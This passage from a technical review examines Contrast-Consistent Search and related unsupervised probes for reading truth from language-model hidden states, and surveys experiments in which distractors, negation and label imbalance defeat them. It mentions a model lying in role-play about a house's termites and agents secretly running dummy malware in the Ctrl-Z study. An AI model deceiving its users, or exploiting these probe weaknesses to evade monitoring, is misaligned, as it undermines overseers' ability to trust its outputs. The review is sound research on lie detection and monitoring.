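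But the averages understate the differences between the methods because they leave out T0. Leaving it out makes sense when comparing with prompting, but less so when comparing CCS with PCA, since both use the same hidden states. CCS was 12.3 points better than PCA on T0, and including T0 widens the average gap from 1.1 points to 2.9. The two-cluster search did even better than CCS on T0, however, so the result still does not show that the CCS loss is necessary.

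Two probes can also have similar accuracy but different directions. In experiments by Fry and colleagues, PCA averaged 73.1% accuracy, two points more than CCS, but the cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.17. When many directions work, two methods can give similar answers with quite different weights. On BoolQ with UnifiedQA's encoder, however, PCA was right on 78.0% of the questions and CCS on 52.3%, so their answers must have differed on at least a quarter of them.

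### Training on a single pair

Burns and colleagues also trained CCS on 1, 2, 4 or more pairs, drawing 32 samples of each size. They trained on the one prompt wording that worked best for prompting the model, and tested on all the wordings. More pairs helped, but CCS sometimes did well after training on just one. The results varied a lot between datasets.

The loss can hardly explain this success, because a single pair has only two possible labellings and almost any direction can bring its loss close to zero if the weights are large enough. The means used for normalisation must also come from a larger set of unlabelled pairs, because a single pair's means are its own hidden states, and subtracting them would leave only zeros.

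The geometry of the hidden states offers a better explanation. In plain gradient descent, training on one pair can only add multiples of that pair's two hidden states to the starting weights. This is only approximately true of the probes that Burns and colleagues trained, because their optimiser rescales each weight's step. To push the two probabilities apart, training adds or subtracts something close to the difference $\delta_1$. The probe then sorts a new question largely by whether that question's difference points the same way as $\delta_1$. This works if correct answers are the main source of variation in the differences, which is also what makes random probes and PCA work.

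### What PCA on differences rewards

PCA seems to ignore logic altogether, but a short derivation shows otherwise. A team at the AI research group EleutherAI published it in 2024, together with VINC-S, an extension of contrastive PCA. Write $a_i = w \cdot \tilde h_i^+$ and $c_i = w \cdot \tilde h_i^-$ for the scores of the two texts in a pair. Normalisation makes both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

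$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - c_i)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^2 + c_i^2\right) - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i c_i$$

PCA chooses the direction $w$ that makes this as large as possible. The first term on the right rewards scores far from zero, much as the confidence loss does. The second term rewards scores with opposite signs, because $-2a_ic_i$ is positive only when one score is positive and the other negative. Taking differences between a text and its opposite therefore already favors consistency, and the CCS loss partly duplicates this preference.

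It is stricter, though. Each pair of scores below has a difference of 4 and so counts equally for PCA, but the CCS losses are very different (with $b = 0$):

| Scores $a$, $c$ | $a^2 + c^2$ | $-2ac$ | PCA total | Probabilities | CCS loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −2 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 3, −1 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 0.95, 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 4, 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0.98, 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 5, 1 | 26 | −10 | 16 | 0.99, 0.73 | 1.06 |

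In the last row, the probe gives both texts a probability above one half. PCA allows this because large scores make up for their shared sign. All four rows still lead to the same answer, so CCS's stricter criterion improves accuracy only if it leads training to a better direction.

### Which part of the loss matters?

Schouten and Bloem tested this by removing one part of the CCS loss at a time, using the symmetric version of the confidence loss. They trained probes on hidden states from layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, with 30 random starting points for each of five datasets on which ordinary CCS works well.

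| Average accuracy (%) | Full loss | Confidence loss only | Consistency loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish-English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

The confidence loss alone did nearly as well as the full loss, although its accuracy varied more between starting points on some datasets. The consistency loss alone did little better than the random probes that Fry and colleagues tested on other models. The original argument for CCS would suggest the opposite.

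Schouten and Bloem checked whether the confidence loss did more than stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. A probe can give that answer either by shrinking its weights to zero or by using a direction along which the training data do not vary. They prevented the first by fixing the length of the weight vector and the second by removing the directions without variation. With both changes, a probe trained on the consistency loss alone still reached only 58% on IMDB.

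The remaining problem is directions along which the data vary little. The scores there are all close to zero, so both probabilities are near one half and sum to almost one. This makes the consistency loss low even if the two scores are unrelated. The confidence loss is low only when scores are far from zero, which, for weights of a given length, requires a direction with high variance.

The trained probes fit this explanation. On IMDB, probes trained only for consistency had almost no component along the main directions of variance, while those trained only for confidence had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance. Probes trained with full CCS were in between. The confidence loss helps CCS find truth when truth is prominent, but it would equally help it find any other prominent feature that depends on the appended answer.

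### Consistency relative to variance

Schouten and Bloem argue that CCS should look for relative consistency instead. The sum of the two scores in a pair should be small compared with the scores themselves. One version of their method minimises the ratio

$$R(w) = \frac{\sum_i (a_i + c_i)^2}{\sum_i \left(a_i^2 + c_i^2\right)}$$

This ratio is 0 if the scores in every pair are exact opposites, 1 if they are uncorrelated and 2 if they are identical. Multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change the ratio, so low variance alone doesn't give a direction a lower ratio. The four example pairs in the table of scores, taken one at a time, have ratios of 0, 0.4, 1 and about 1.4.

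The other version subtracts the denominator instead of dividing by it, which leaves $2\sum_i a_i c_i$. This can be written as $w^\top M w$, with

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\tilde h_i^+ (\tilde h_i^-)^\top + \tilde h_i^- (\tilde h_i^+)^\top\right]$$

The weight vector of length one that minimises it is a solution of the eigenproblem

$$M w = \kappa w$$

An eigenvector of the matrix $M$ is a direction that $M$ only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue $\kappa$ is the scaling factor. The best direction is the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue. Standard linear algebra finds it directly, without a random starting point or gradient descent. The ratio version is a similar eigenproblem.

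Both versions matched CCS almost exactly on the datasets where CCS was reliable. On the others, their accuracy was usually between that of the best and worst CCS runs. Both versions remove the dependence on random starts but find little that CCS misses.

### Where PCA fails and CCS succeeds

The same experiments provide the clearest evidence that CCS is more than PCA. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on the hidden state of the answer token and, separately, on that of the full stop after it. On statements about cities, every method scored 99% at the answer token. At the full stop, PCA scored 51% while the median CCS probe scored 98%. Two other datasets gave similar results:

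| Accuracy at the full stop (%) | PCA | CCS (median) | Eigenproblem, difference | Eigenproblem, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 51 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 53 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| Comparisons | 56 | 92 | 93 | 94 |

PCA still found directions that tracked truth, but did not rank them first. The direction with the second-greatest variance reached 97% on cities and 92% on Amazon reviews, and the fourth direction reached 94% on comparisons. The first direction tracked some other property that varied more than truth at these full stops. Schouten and Bloem think this direction probably had high variance overall, which can make PCA rank a direction first even if its scores within a pair are not opposites.

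So the consistency requirement matters in some cases. On the cities dataset, it added about 47 points at the full stop but made no difference at the answer token, where truth was already the most prominent contrast. The 2022 experiments normally used the last token of the text, which was the answer itself, and this may be one reason PCA did nearly as well as CCS in them.

### A scale from PCA to consistency

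Fry and colleagues had already tried to identify what CCS optimises. Their midpoint-displacement loss replaces the probabilities with a trade-off between two averages, for a weight vector of length one:

$$L_{\text{MD}} = (\lambda - 1)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - c_i)^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i + c_i)^2$$

The loss falls as the two scores in a pair move apart and rises as their midpoint moves away from zero. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Multiplying out the squares gives a more revealing form:

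$$L_{\text{MD}} = (2\lambda - 1)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(a_i^2 + c_i^2\right) + \frac{2}{n}\sum_i a_i c_i$$

The last term, which favours scores with opposite signs, does not depend on $\lambda$. Only the treatment of overall variance changes, and this places several methods on one scale:

| $\lambda$ | Effect of overall variance on the loss | Corresponding method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowers it | Contrastive PCA |
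| 0.5 | None | Difference version of the eigenproblem |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | Raises it | Closest match to CCS |
| 1 | Raises it slightly more | Minimising the sums only |

Fry and colleagues found the range for CCS empirically, by searching for the value of $\lambda$ that gave directions most similar to those of CCS. This $\lambda$ was at least 0.90 for every dataset and every set of hidden states. The average similarity to CCS was 0.63, compared with 0.17 for PCA and 0.78 between separate runs of CCS. The new loss is therefore a good but inexact approximation of CCS.

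This is consistent with Schouten and Bloem's finding that the confidence loss pulls CCS towards high variance, because they compared CCS with the consistency loss alone, the bottom row of the table. CCS is slightly above that row and far from PCA. Even a small reward for separating the scores can matter a great deal, because a large hidden state leaves many directions that are almost perfectly consistent on the training pairs, and the reward determines which of them training picks.

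When Fry and colleagues instead chose $\lambda$ for accuracy, the average rose to 75.6%, compared with 71.1% for CCS. Choosing $\lambda$ this way required labelled training questions, so the 4.5-point gain does not show that an unsupervised method beats CCS. The search often chose a value at or near 0, which is essentially PCA, and PCA reached 73.1% with nothing to tune. They conclude that the contrast pairs drive the success of CCS and that the exact loss is not essential. The results at the full stop show that this conclusion holds only where several reasonable losses lead to good directions.

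### Balanced answers

The 2022 datasets were balanced between the two answers, which may also have made truth easier to find. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a 2023 post, argues that imbalance impairs CCS and other contrast-pair methods.

The simplified model of the differences suggests why. If a share $q$ of the questions have the answer "yes", the variance that truth contributes is

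$$4q(1-q)\,a^2$$

The variance due to truth is $a^2$ when the answers are balanced, but only $0.36\,a^2$ when 90% of them are "yes". If truth accounts for half of the total variance in the balanced case, it accounts for about a quarter in the unbalanced one, so another feature can more easily become the most prominent.

Normalisation adds a further difficulty, because subtracting the means puts the "yes" questions at an average of $0.2a$ along the truth direction and the "no" questions at $-1.8a$. Most questions are then close to the boundary at zero, where a little noise changes the answer. Balancing the dataset avoids both problems, but it requires knowing the answers, or at least how often each one is correct.

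### When more than one feature is consistent

The eigenvalues can show when a dataset contains several contrasts. If the pairs differ only in truth, one eigenvalue should stand out from the rest. Schouten and Bloem found this pattern for Amazon reviews. Where the eigenvalues were more even, CCS tended to depend on its starting point. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy at the answer token ranged from 49% to 90%.

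On COPA, the dataset about causes and effects, two eigenvalues stood out. The direction with the stronger eigenvalue scored only 53%. Schouten and Bloem looked at the pairs with the most extreme scores, and this direction appeared to track whether an answer described something good or bad. In an example where a host served dinner to his guests, "His guests went hungry" got a high score and "His guests were gracious" got a low one.

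The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs, at 68%. The model apparently represented the answers to some extent, but pleasantness was a more consistent contrast between the two options than truth was.

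## Do the probes follow the model's beliefs or other prominent features?

On COPA, pleasantness happened to be a stronger contrast than truth. Other researchers have deliberately added a feature to the questions that is unrelated to the correct answers, trained a probe as usual, and checked whether its answers match the added feature or the correct answers. A probe that follows the added feature has failed to find the correct answers, but it may still follow the model's beliefs, because added text can change those beliefs.

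### Banana and Shed

Farquhar and colleagues began with a meaningless feature, using film reviews and hidden states from Chinchilla. Each text ended with the label "positive" or "negative", to which they added "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. Both texts in a pair got the same extra word.

They trained each kind of probe with 50 random seeds. CCS, contrastive PCA and k-means (a standard clustering method) all classified sentiment well without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to about 50% with them. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the extra word instead. The CCS runs split into two groups, and in many runs the probe distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

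This is the clearest case of a probe that does not follow a belief, since whether a review is positive cannot depend on a random word after it. The model still represented the reviews' sentiment. In a plot, its hidden states were grouped by sentiment, though less prominently than by the random word.

The result also depended on how prominent the correct answer was. On DBpedia, a dataset of article topics, the correct topic remained the main contrast in Chinchilla's hidden states, and PCA and k-means still found it. CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the extra word. With T5 on the same dataset, all the unsupervised methods were close to chance, although a supervised probe solved the task. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that T5 encodes the topic linearly, but they report the supervised probe's accuracy on its own training data, and a linear probe can memorise a small training set.

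Their set-up differed from the original in two ways that might matter. They used one prompt wording instead of about nine, but found no major effect when they tried several. They also reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the one with the lowest loss. Choosing the run with the lowest loss would not reliably select a probe for sentiment, since a probe for the extra word can have an equally low loss.

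### A character's stated opinion

Real datasets do not contain randomly inserted words like "banana", so the next experiment used a more natural feature, a character's stated opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert at judging film reviews whose answers everyone agrees with and always copies. It then gave the review, followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. It ended with the question "What do you think?" and the answer "I think it is", completed with one of the two labels.

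On Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes now predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. They did so at every layer that Farquhar and colleagues examined. This time, CCS gave similar results across seeds.

They acknowledge that the probe may not be tracking an opinion. Alice's sentence and the last sentence each contain "positive" or "negative", and a probe that only detects whether the two words match would give the same answers.

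Another possible explanation is that the probe tracks whether "I think it is positive" fits the story in the prompt. If everyone copies Alice, a reader who accepts the story should expect the speaker to repeat her answer. The probe would then follow Alice, and could still be detecting something the model believes about the text. The experiment therefore shows that a stated opinion can replace the review's sentiment as what the probe tracks, but not that the probe tracks Alice's beliefs or misses the model's own.

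### An opinion the model has to infer

In the third experiment, Alice no longer states her opinion about the question, so matching words cannot explain the result. Each prompt to Chinchilla contained three worked examples in which Alice chose between two topics for a short text, followed by a new text for her to classify. In the altered version, she was an anti-capitalist who gave the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company. In one example, she chose "Animal" for "Phase is an audio Company". Half of the new texts were about companies.

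Farquhar and colleagues used only the other half to decide which sign of the probe meant "yes". Otherwise, they might have reversed the sign of a probe that gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, which would have made it look correct.

All the CCS probes did fairly well on the other topics. On companies, almost half of them gave Alice's answer and the rest gave the correct one. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic, though a plot of the hidden states showed four clusters, so they could have divided the texts by Alice's answer instead.

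It is debatable which group of CCS probes was right. The text ended with 'Alice says "Choice 1"' or 'Alice says "Choice 2"', and this Alice would choose the wrong topic for a company. A probe that matched her answers might therefore be tracking the truth of the sentence as written, and one that gave the correct topic might be ignoring part of it. But the two groups gave opposite answers about companies, so at most one can match what the model believes about any single question. Both groups were trained on the same hidden states with the same loss, and only the random starting weights determined which group a probe fell into.

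### Three ways to ask the same question

The fourth experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with no added distractor. Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla whether given answers were true or false. They compared a plain prompt with a "literal" one, which included instructions to interpret each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. In a third prompt, they presented the same instructions as ones given to a Professor Smith.

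The unsupervised methods were less accurate with the plain prompt than with either of the other prompts, and the difference was largest for PCA and k-means. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge should not be sensitive to such details, and that the theory of CCS does not specify which prompt to use.

Their practical point is sound, but an instruction to avoid myths is relevant when the questions are about myths. It could change what the model computes about each answer, as well as which feature the probe finds. With the plain prompt, for example, the hidden states might more strongly represent what people commonly say. Accuracy alone can't distinguish a change in the model's computation from a change in the feature the probe finds.

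The results also varied by model. T5-FLAN-XXL is a version of T5 that its developers trained further to follow instructions.

| Experiment | Chinchilla | T5 | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words (film reviews) | Probes often followed the word | Similar, with lower accuracy | More resistant, but CCS runs split |
| Stated opinion | Followed Alice after one mention | Followed Alice after one mention | Needed several mentions, and CCS runs split |
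| Implied opinion | Almost half of CCS probes followed Alice | CCS mostly detected whether the topic was a company | Stayed accurate |
| TruthfulQA wordings | Plain prompt did worst | Mostly close to chance | Less systematic differences |

Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the extra training made T5-FLAN-XXL more robust. This suggests that the failures are not inevitable, but a user who cannot check the answers would not know whether a given model was robust enough.

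### Statements and their negations

Burns and colleagues justified their method by the logic of negation, which the film reviews and topic questions test only indirectly. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested the method on simple statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", using LLaMA 30B, a 60-layer model from Meta.

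They first examined supervised probes with several hidden layers, following an earlier design by Azaria and Mitchell. They trained these on statements about some topics and tested them on others. The probes did well until the test statements contained a negation:

| Accuracy (%) | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
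| Negated facts, with other negations in training | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Negated company statements | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Negated company statements, with other negations in training | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

An accuracy of 37.3% is too low to come from guessing. The probe systematically got answers backwards, as it would if the "not" had too little effect on its output. Training on negated statements about another topic helped only somewhat. High accuracy on statements without negation was therefore poor evidence that these probes tracked truth, even though they were trained with labels.

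Levinstein and Herrmann then trained CCS on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, depending on the run, despite a very low loss. They give detailed figures for probes with one hidden layer of 100 units:

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy (%) | Average probability, plain statements | Average probability, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2 | 0.968 | 0.035 |
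| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2 | 0.389 | 0.601 |

At layers 60 and 56, the probe was detecting negation. It classified nearly every plain statement as true and nearly every negated statement as false, although only about half of each were true. At layer 52, it reached a low loss in some other way but was no more accurate.

Levinstein and Herrmann normalised their data, but subtracting the means prevents the solution found at layers 60 and 56 only when the probe is linear. A probe with a hidden layer can still use any other difference between the two groups, such as the shape of their distributions. The hidden layer may therefore explain how these probes detected negation, but it may not fully explain why CCS missed truth, because Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes across the variants they tried. The small datasets probably also contributed. The company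 set had 550 negated statements, and LLaMA 30B's hidden states have 6,656 entries, so a linear probe could fit almost any labelling of that many pairs.

### Can coherence single out truth?

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that no test of coherence could be enough. Let $x$ be a statement and $P(x)$ some other property, such as that most people believe $x$. The laws of probability guarantee that

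$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1$$

The probability that $x$ is true and widely believed, plus the probability that it is false or not widely believed, is always one. A probe could therefore be coherent while tracking "true and widely believed". Adding the other axioms of probability would rule out some properties, but many besides truth would remain.

The equation is correct, but this example is a weaker rival to truth than it appears. If a true statement is known to few people, it is not widely believed, and its negation is false, so neither is both true and widely believed. A probe that checked both texts for this property would output two zeros, giving a CCS loss of 1. To satisfy the equation, the probe has to apply one property to plain statements and the opposite property to negated ones. Another of their examples, "most people believe $x$", avoids this problem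 when most people have made up their minds about $x$.

### Truth and polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation for the trouble with negation. They studied several models, mainly LLaMA3-8B, and found that two directions account for most of the linear information about truth. They approximate the hidden state of a statement as

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

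Here $\mu$ is the average for statements of that topic and form, and $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The polarity $p$ is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both forms. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones.

A linear probe with weights $w$ gives the centred hidden state a score of

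$$\tau\left(w \cdot t_G + p\, w \cdot t_P\right)$$

If all the training statements are plain, $p$ is always 1, and training does not favor one direction over the other. On negated statements, the second term changes sign. If the probe relies more on $t_P$ than on $t_G$, it misclassifies most of those statements, which fits the accuracies below 50% that Levinstein and Herrmann found for supervised probes (though their probes were not linear).

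The same model does not explain the failure of CCS. Suppose a pair contains a plain statement with truth value $\tau$ and its negation. After centring, the two hidden states are

$$\tau\,(t_G + t_P) \quad\text{and}\quad \tau\,(-t_G + t_P)$$

Their sum is $2\tau\, t_P$ and their difference is $2\tau\, t_G$. The consistency loss pushes the weights away from $t_P$, and the confidence loss rewards $t_G$. If the model were accurate, CCS on these pairs should find the general truth direction without labels. (This step is a consequence of the equation rather than a published finding.)

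CCS did better in Bürger and colleagues' own tests, which used pairs of the same kind. On topics left out of training, it averaged 84.8%, compared with 94.6% for logistic regression. CCS's accuracy also varied much more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points against 0.7. Bürger and colleagues used layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, where true and false statements were furthest apart. Levinstein and Herrmann used the last few layers of an older model. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results.

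They also tested the probes on lies told in role-play. In one scenario, an estate agent has to sell a house with a hidden termite problem, and a buyer asks about bugs. LLaMA3-8B wrote the agent's replies, and the first author sorted them by hand into lies and truthful answers. On the 104 unambiguous replies, CCS averaged 73% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and logistic regression averaged 79%. A method by Bürger and colleagues reached 93.8%. It combines the general truth direction with a separate direction for telling plain statements from negated ones.

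These results come closer to testing belief than accuracy on trivia does, because the model's reply contradicts information it was given. But the prompt states that the house has termites, so a probe could succeed by detecting the conflict between the reply and the prompt, without detecting anything the model had concluded on its own.

### Text after the answer

If a probe tracks whether the model takes a claim to be true, adding a few neutral words after the claim should not change the probe's output much. *Discovering Latent Knowledge* almost always placed the answer at the end of the text, so in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger added text after it.

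On UnifiedQA, the endings had no effect on CCS. On the last layer of GPT-J, a full stop made no difference either, but "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much less accurate. Supervised logistic regression was unaffected, so a linear probe could still read the answers from that layer. CCS also did better eight layers earlier than it did on the last layer.

Roger suggests that GPT-J's last layer keeps mainly what it needs to predict the next word. When the prompt ends with the answer, that information may be closely related to whether the answer is correct, but after "Mark for this question:" other information becomes more useful for the prediction. His explanation is speculative, but it fits the results by layer. The experiment shows that CCS on the last layer can depend on what the model is about to write, not that GPT-J's beliefs about the answers changed. This dependence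 is a problem for a method meant to work independently of the model's output.

### Professors, punctuation and tense

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader set of tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, which they also summarised in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They compared CCS and PCA with random probes and several ways of prompting the model. They also trained a supervised probe on easy questions about which of two numbers is larger, to see whether it would work on harder tasks. All the probes used the layer where CCS did best on the unaltered mathematics questions, which gave CCS some advantage.

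The first task used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 8B saw a problem with a correct and an incorrect solution, and had to judge the claim that the first was more correct than the second without writing out any reasoning. In separate experiments, the researchers added one of these features to the problems, always favouring or altering one of the two solutions at random:

| Added feature | What changed | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
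|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt said that a professor had given the same answer as one solution | Fell by over 10 points |
| Punctuation | One solution had extra full stops, question marks and exclamation marks | Within 5 points of the original |
| Tense | One solution was in the past or future tense | Within 2 points of the original |

Canavan and colleagues hypothesise that the professor's view is more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense, so unsupervised methods are more likely to find it. That may be right, but they infer each feature's prominence from the same drops in accuracy that prominence is supposed to explain. A separate measure, such as each feature's share of the variance in the differences, would make the explanation easier to test.

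The professor's answer is also the only one of the three features that could reasonably affect the model's beliefs. An 8-billion-parameter model may be unsure which solution is correct if it can't work through the problem, and a professor's answer is usually good evidence. If the model took that answer into account, even a probe that read its beliefs perfectly would become less accurate. Prompting the model also became less accurate, as expected if the professor's answer had changed the model's own judgement. Punctuation and tense, which aren't evidence about which solution is correct, had little effect.

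### Asking for one feature and getting another

Canavan and colleagues tested a more natural conflict using LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for whether it is correct and another for its political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. They asked whether the statement was factually correct in one prompt and whether it was left-wing in the other.

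When the prompt was about political leaning, every method's answers were mostly right. When it was about factual correctness, the answers still matched political leaning better than correctness for every method except ensembles of PCA probes.

A similar thing happened with Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites. The prompt asked either whether a comment was toxic or whether it was sexually explicit. Even when it asked about sexual content, the labels from every method except one form of prompting matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual content, or better.

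These distractors are harder to dismiss than "Banana", because they were already in the data and the prompt said clearly which feature the researchers wanted. They are a serious problem for anyone who wants accurate labels, but they make it harder to tell whether the probe or the model failed. Llama 3.1 8B may not know whether many of the PolitiFact statements are correct, and it may tend to judge statements from one side of politics as more accurate. A probe that reported that tendency would be following something like a biased belief. Ordinary prompting failed in the same way on LIAR, so the probes were not contradicting a correct answer from the model.

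### Training mostly on one answer

The third set of experiments varied how often each answer was correct in the training data. If a company wants to detect malicious code, for example, nearly all of its unlabelled examples will be harmless.

On GSM8K, the researchers varied the share of correct solutions from 0% to 100%. Under the simplified model of unbalanced data, the probes should fail at both extremes. If every solution is correct, every "yes" text is true and every "no" text is false, so subtracting each group's mean should remove truth along with the label. CCS and PCA did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, but when all were incorrect, both did about as well as on balanced data, or better.

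Canavan and colleagues call this result surprising. Perhaps some wrong solutions are more obviously wrong than others, and a probe could learn that difference from wrong solutions alone, then use it to recognise correct ones. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. In any case, balance between the answers is not always necessary, and the direction of the imbalance can matter as much as its size.

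A more realistic test used sequences of ten commands from Ctrl-Z, an earlier study of AI agents working on a computer. In the malicious sequences, the agent downloaded and ran dummy malware while supposedly doing another job. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of the training data. When 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model. CCS could reach about 0.75 on the 8B model with balanced data.

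Remarkably, a linear probe trained with labels for which of two numbers is larger detected malware better than probes trained on unlabelled examples of the malware task itself. All the probes used the same hidden states, so the information needed to detect malware was there, and the unsupervised methods failed to pick it out.

Canavan and colleagues attribute the low scores on balanced data partly to distracting features such as length, though they note in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths. A feature that varies widely within each group can still distract a probe, even if it doesn't help tell the groups apart. A different flaw in the data could have made the task easier. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones, so a probe could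 partly separate the two by style.

### Questions without a factual answer

A good probe should also indicate when the model has no definite answer. Canavan and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 70B with a mix of GSM8K solutions and political claims about what ought to be done. They wanted very high scores for correct solutions, very low scores for incorrect ones, and intermediate scores for the political claims.

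They measured this as the share of the total variance in the scores that comes from the mathematics. If $G$ stands for the mathematics scores, $P$ for the political scores and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ for their means, their formula simplifies to

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

If both sets of scores have the same distribution, the result is 50%. If the means are equal but the political scores have a tenth of the other set's variance, it is about 91%. If both sets have a variance of 1 but their means are 4 apart, it is 10%.

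Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but none of the unsupervised methods or those trained on easy questions reached a relative confidence of 60%. CCS separated mathematics from politics instead of true from false. A method that repeatedly prompted the model with its own earlier answers did well on mathematics but classified all the politically liberal claims as correct.

CCS's confidence loss pushes the probe towards certainty whatever the model's own degree of belief, as Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out in 2023. Suppose a model is 60% sure that a statement is true. A probe that gave 0.6 to the statement and 0.4 to its negation would have a loss of 0.16, but changing these to 0.99 and 0.01 would reduce the loss to 0.0001. The confidence loss can't be the only cause of overconfidence, because methods that don't use it were overconfident too.

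It is less clear what the result shows about the model's beliefs. The model may have no belief about a political claim, but it may also favour one side, and then a confident score would not be a mistake. A probe that separates mathematics questions from political ones is easier to judge, because it is not measuring how strongly the model believes each claim.

### Ensembles and easy questions

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of making the probes more robust. If the most prominent feature is the wrong one, a less prominent one may be right, so they combined the scores of 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions. In one version, each probe labelled the training questions and received a weight of 1 if it agreed with the existing ensemble on more than half of them, and −1 otherwise. The negative weight stops probes with opposite signs from cancelling each other out.

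The other idea was to use labels from easy questions to steer the search. One method trained a single probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and a supervised loss on the number comparisons. Another gave more weight to ensemble members with higher AUROC on the easy questions. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 got about 55 times the weight of one at chance.

None of these methods worked reliably. Ensembles of PCA directions avoided following political leaning on LIAR, but they didn't solve the corresponding problem on Civil Comments. Rescaling the members of an ensemble to have equal variance made performance worse on the mathematics problems with a professor's opinion. Cluster-Norm, a modified form of normalisation, didn't appreciably improve CCS or PCA on those problems.

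The researchers list several limits to their conclusions. They did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model, consistency requirements more sophisticated than those of CCS, or models that deliberately try to interfere with the probe. They concede that mixing mathematics and politics is unrealistic, and that the large difference between the two may have caused some of the failures. Someone with unbalanced data could also use a weak classifier to estimate the labels and resample the examples, though a prominent distractor might mislead that classifier too.

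### The case for the probes

On ordinary datasets, unsupervised probes often find the correct answers, and the same direction can work for several tasks. Roger trained one CCS probe on all the datasets a model could solve and found it was about as accurate as probes trained separately on each. This is better evidence of a shared feature than the 2022 transfer results, because one direction had to fit all the datasets at once. He adds that nobody knows whether the shared feature corresponds to the model's beliefs.

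Many of the failures also required unusual conditions, such as ending every film review with a random word or telling the model that everybody copies Alice. Small changes in style made little difference on the mathematics problems, and T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by some distractors than T5 was. Farquhar and colleagues expect that better methods could avoid distractors as crude as "Banana" and "Shed", but they are more worried about the opinions of simulated characters.

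These risks may be acceptable for sorting reviews or answering familiar questions, where users could detect a bad probe with a small labelled sample. But CCS was meant for questions without such a sample, and high accuracy on familiar questions doesn't show whether a probe follows the model's belief or human opinion. Canavan and colleagues warn that an unsupervised method could therefore fail without its users noticing until it had done serious harm.

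*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) reports that standard anomaly-detection methods can detect, without labelled examples, when a model is not tracking the truth. But these methods monitor the model, so they may miss a probe that follows the wrong feature while the model is working normally.

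## Can better normalisation, more constraints or other objectives repair the method?

CCS fails when some other feature is more prominent than truth, so most proposed repairs either remove that feature or add a requirement that it shouldn't be able to meet. Schouten and Bloem replaced CCS training with an eigenproblem, which removed the dependence on random starts but still finds whichever consistent contrast is strongest. Canavan and colleagues tried ensembles and easy-question labels, but neither worked reliably. Other researchers have changed the normalisation, required paraphrases to get the same answer, or searched for labels directly without a probe.

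### Cluster normalisation

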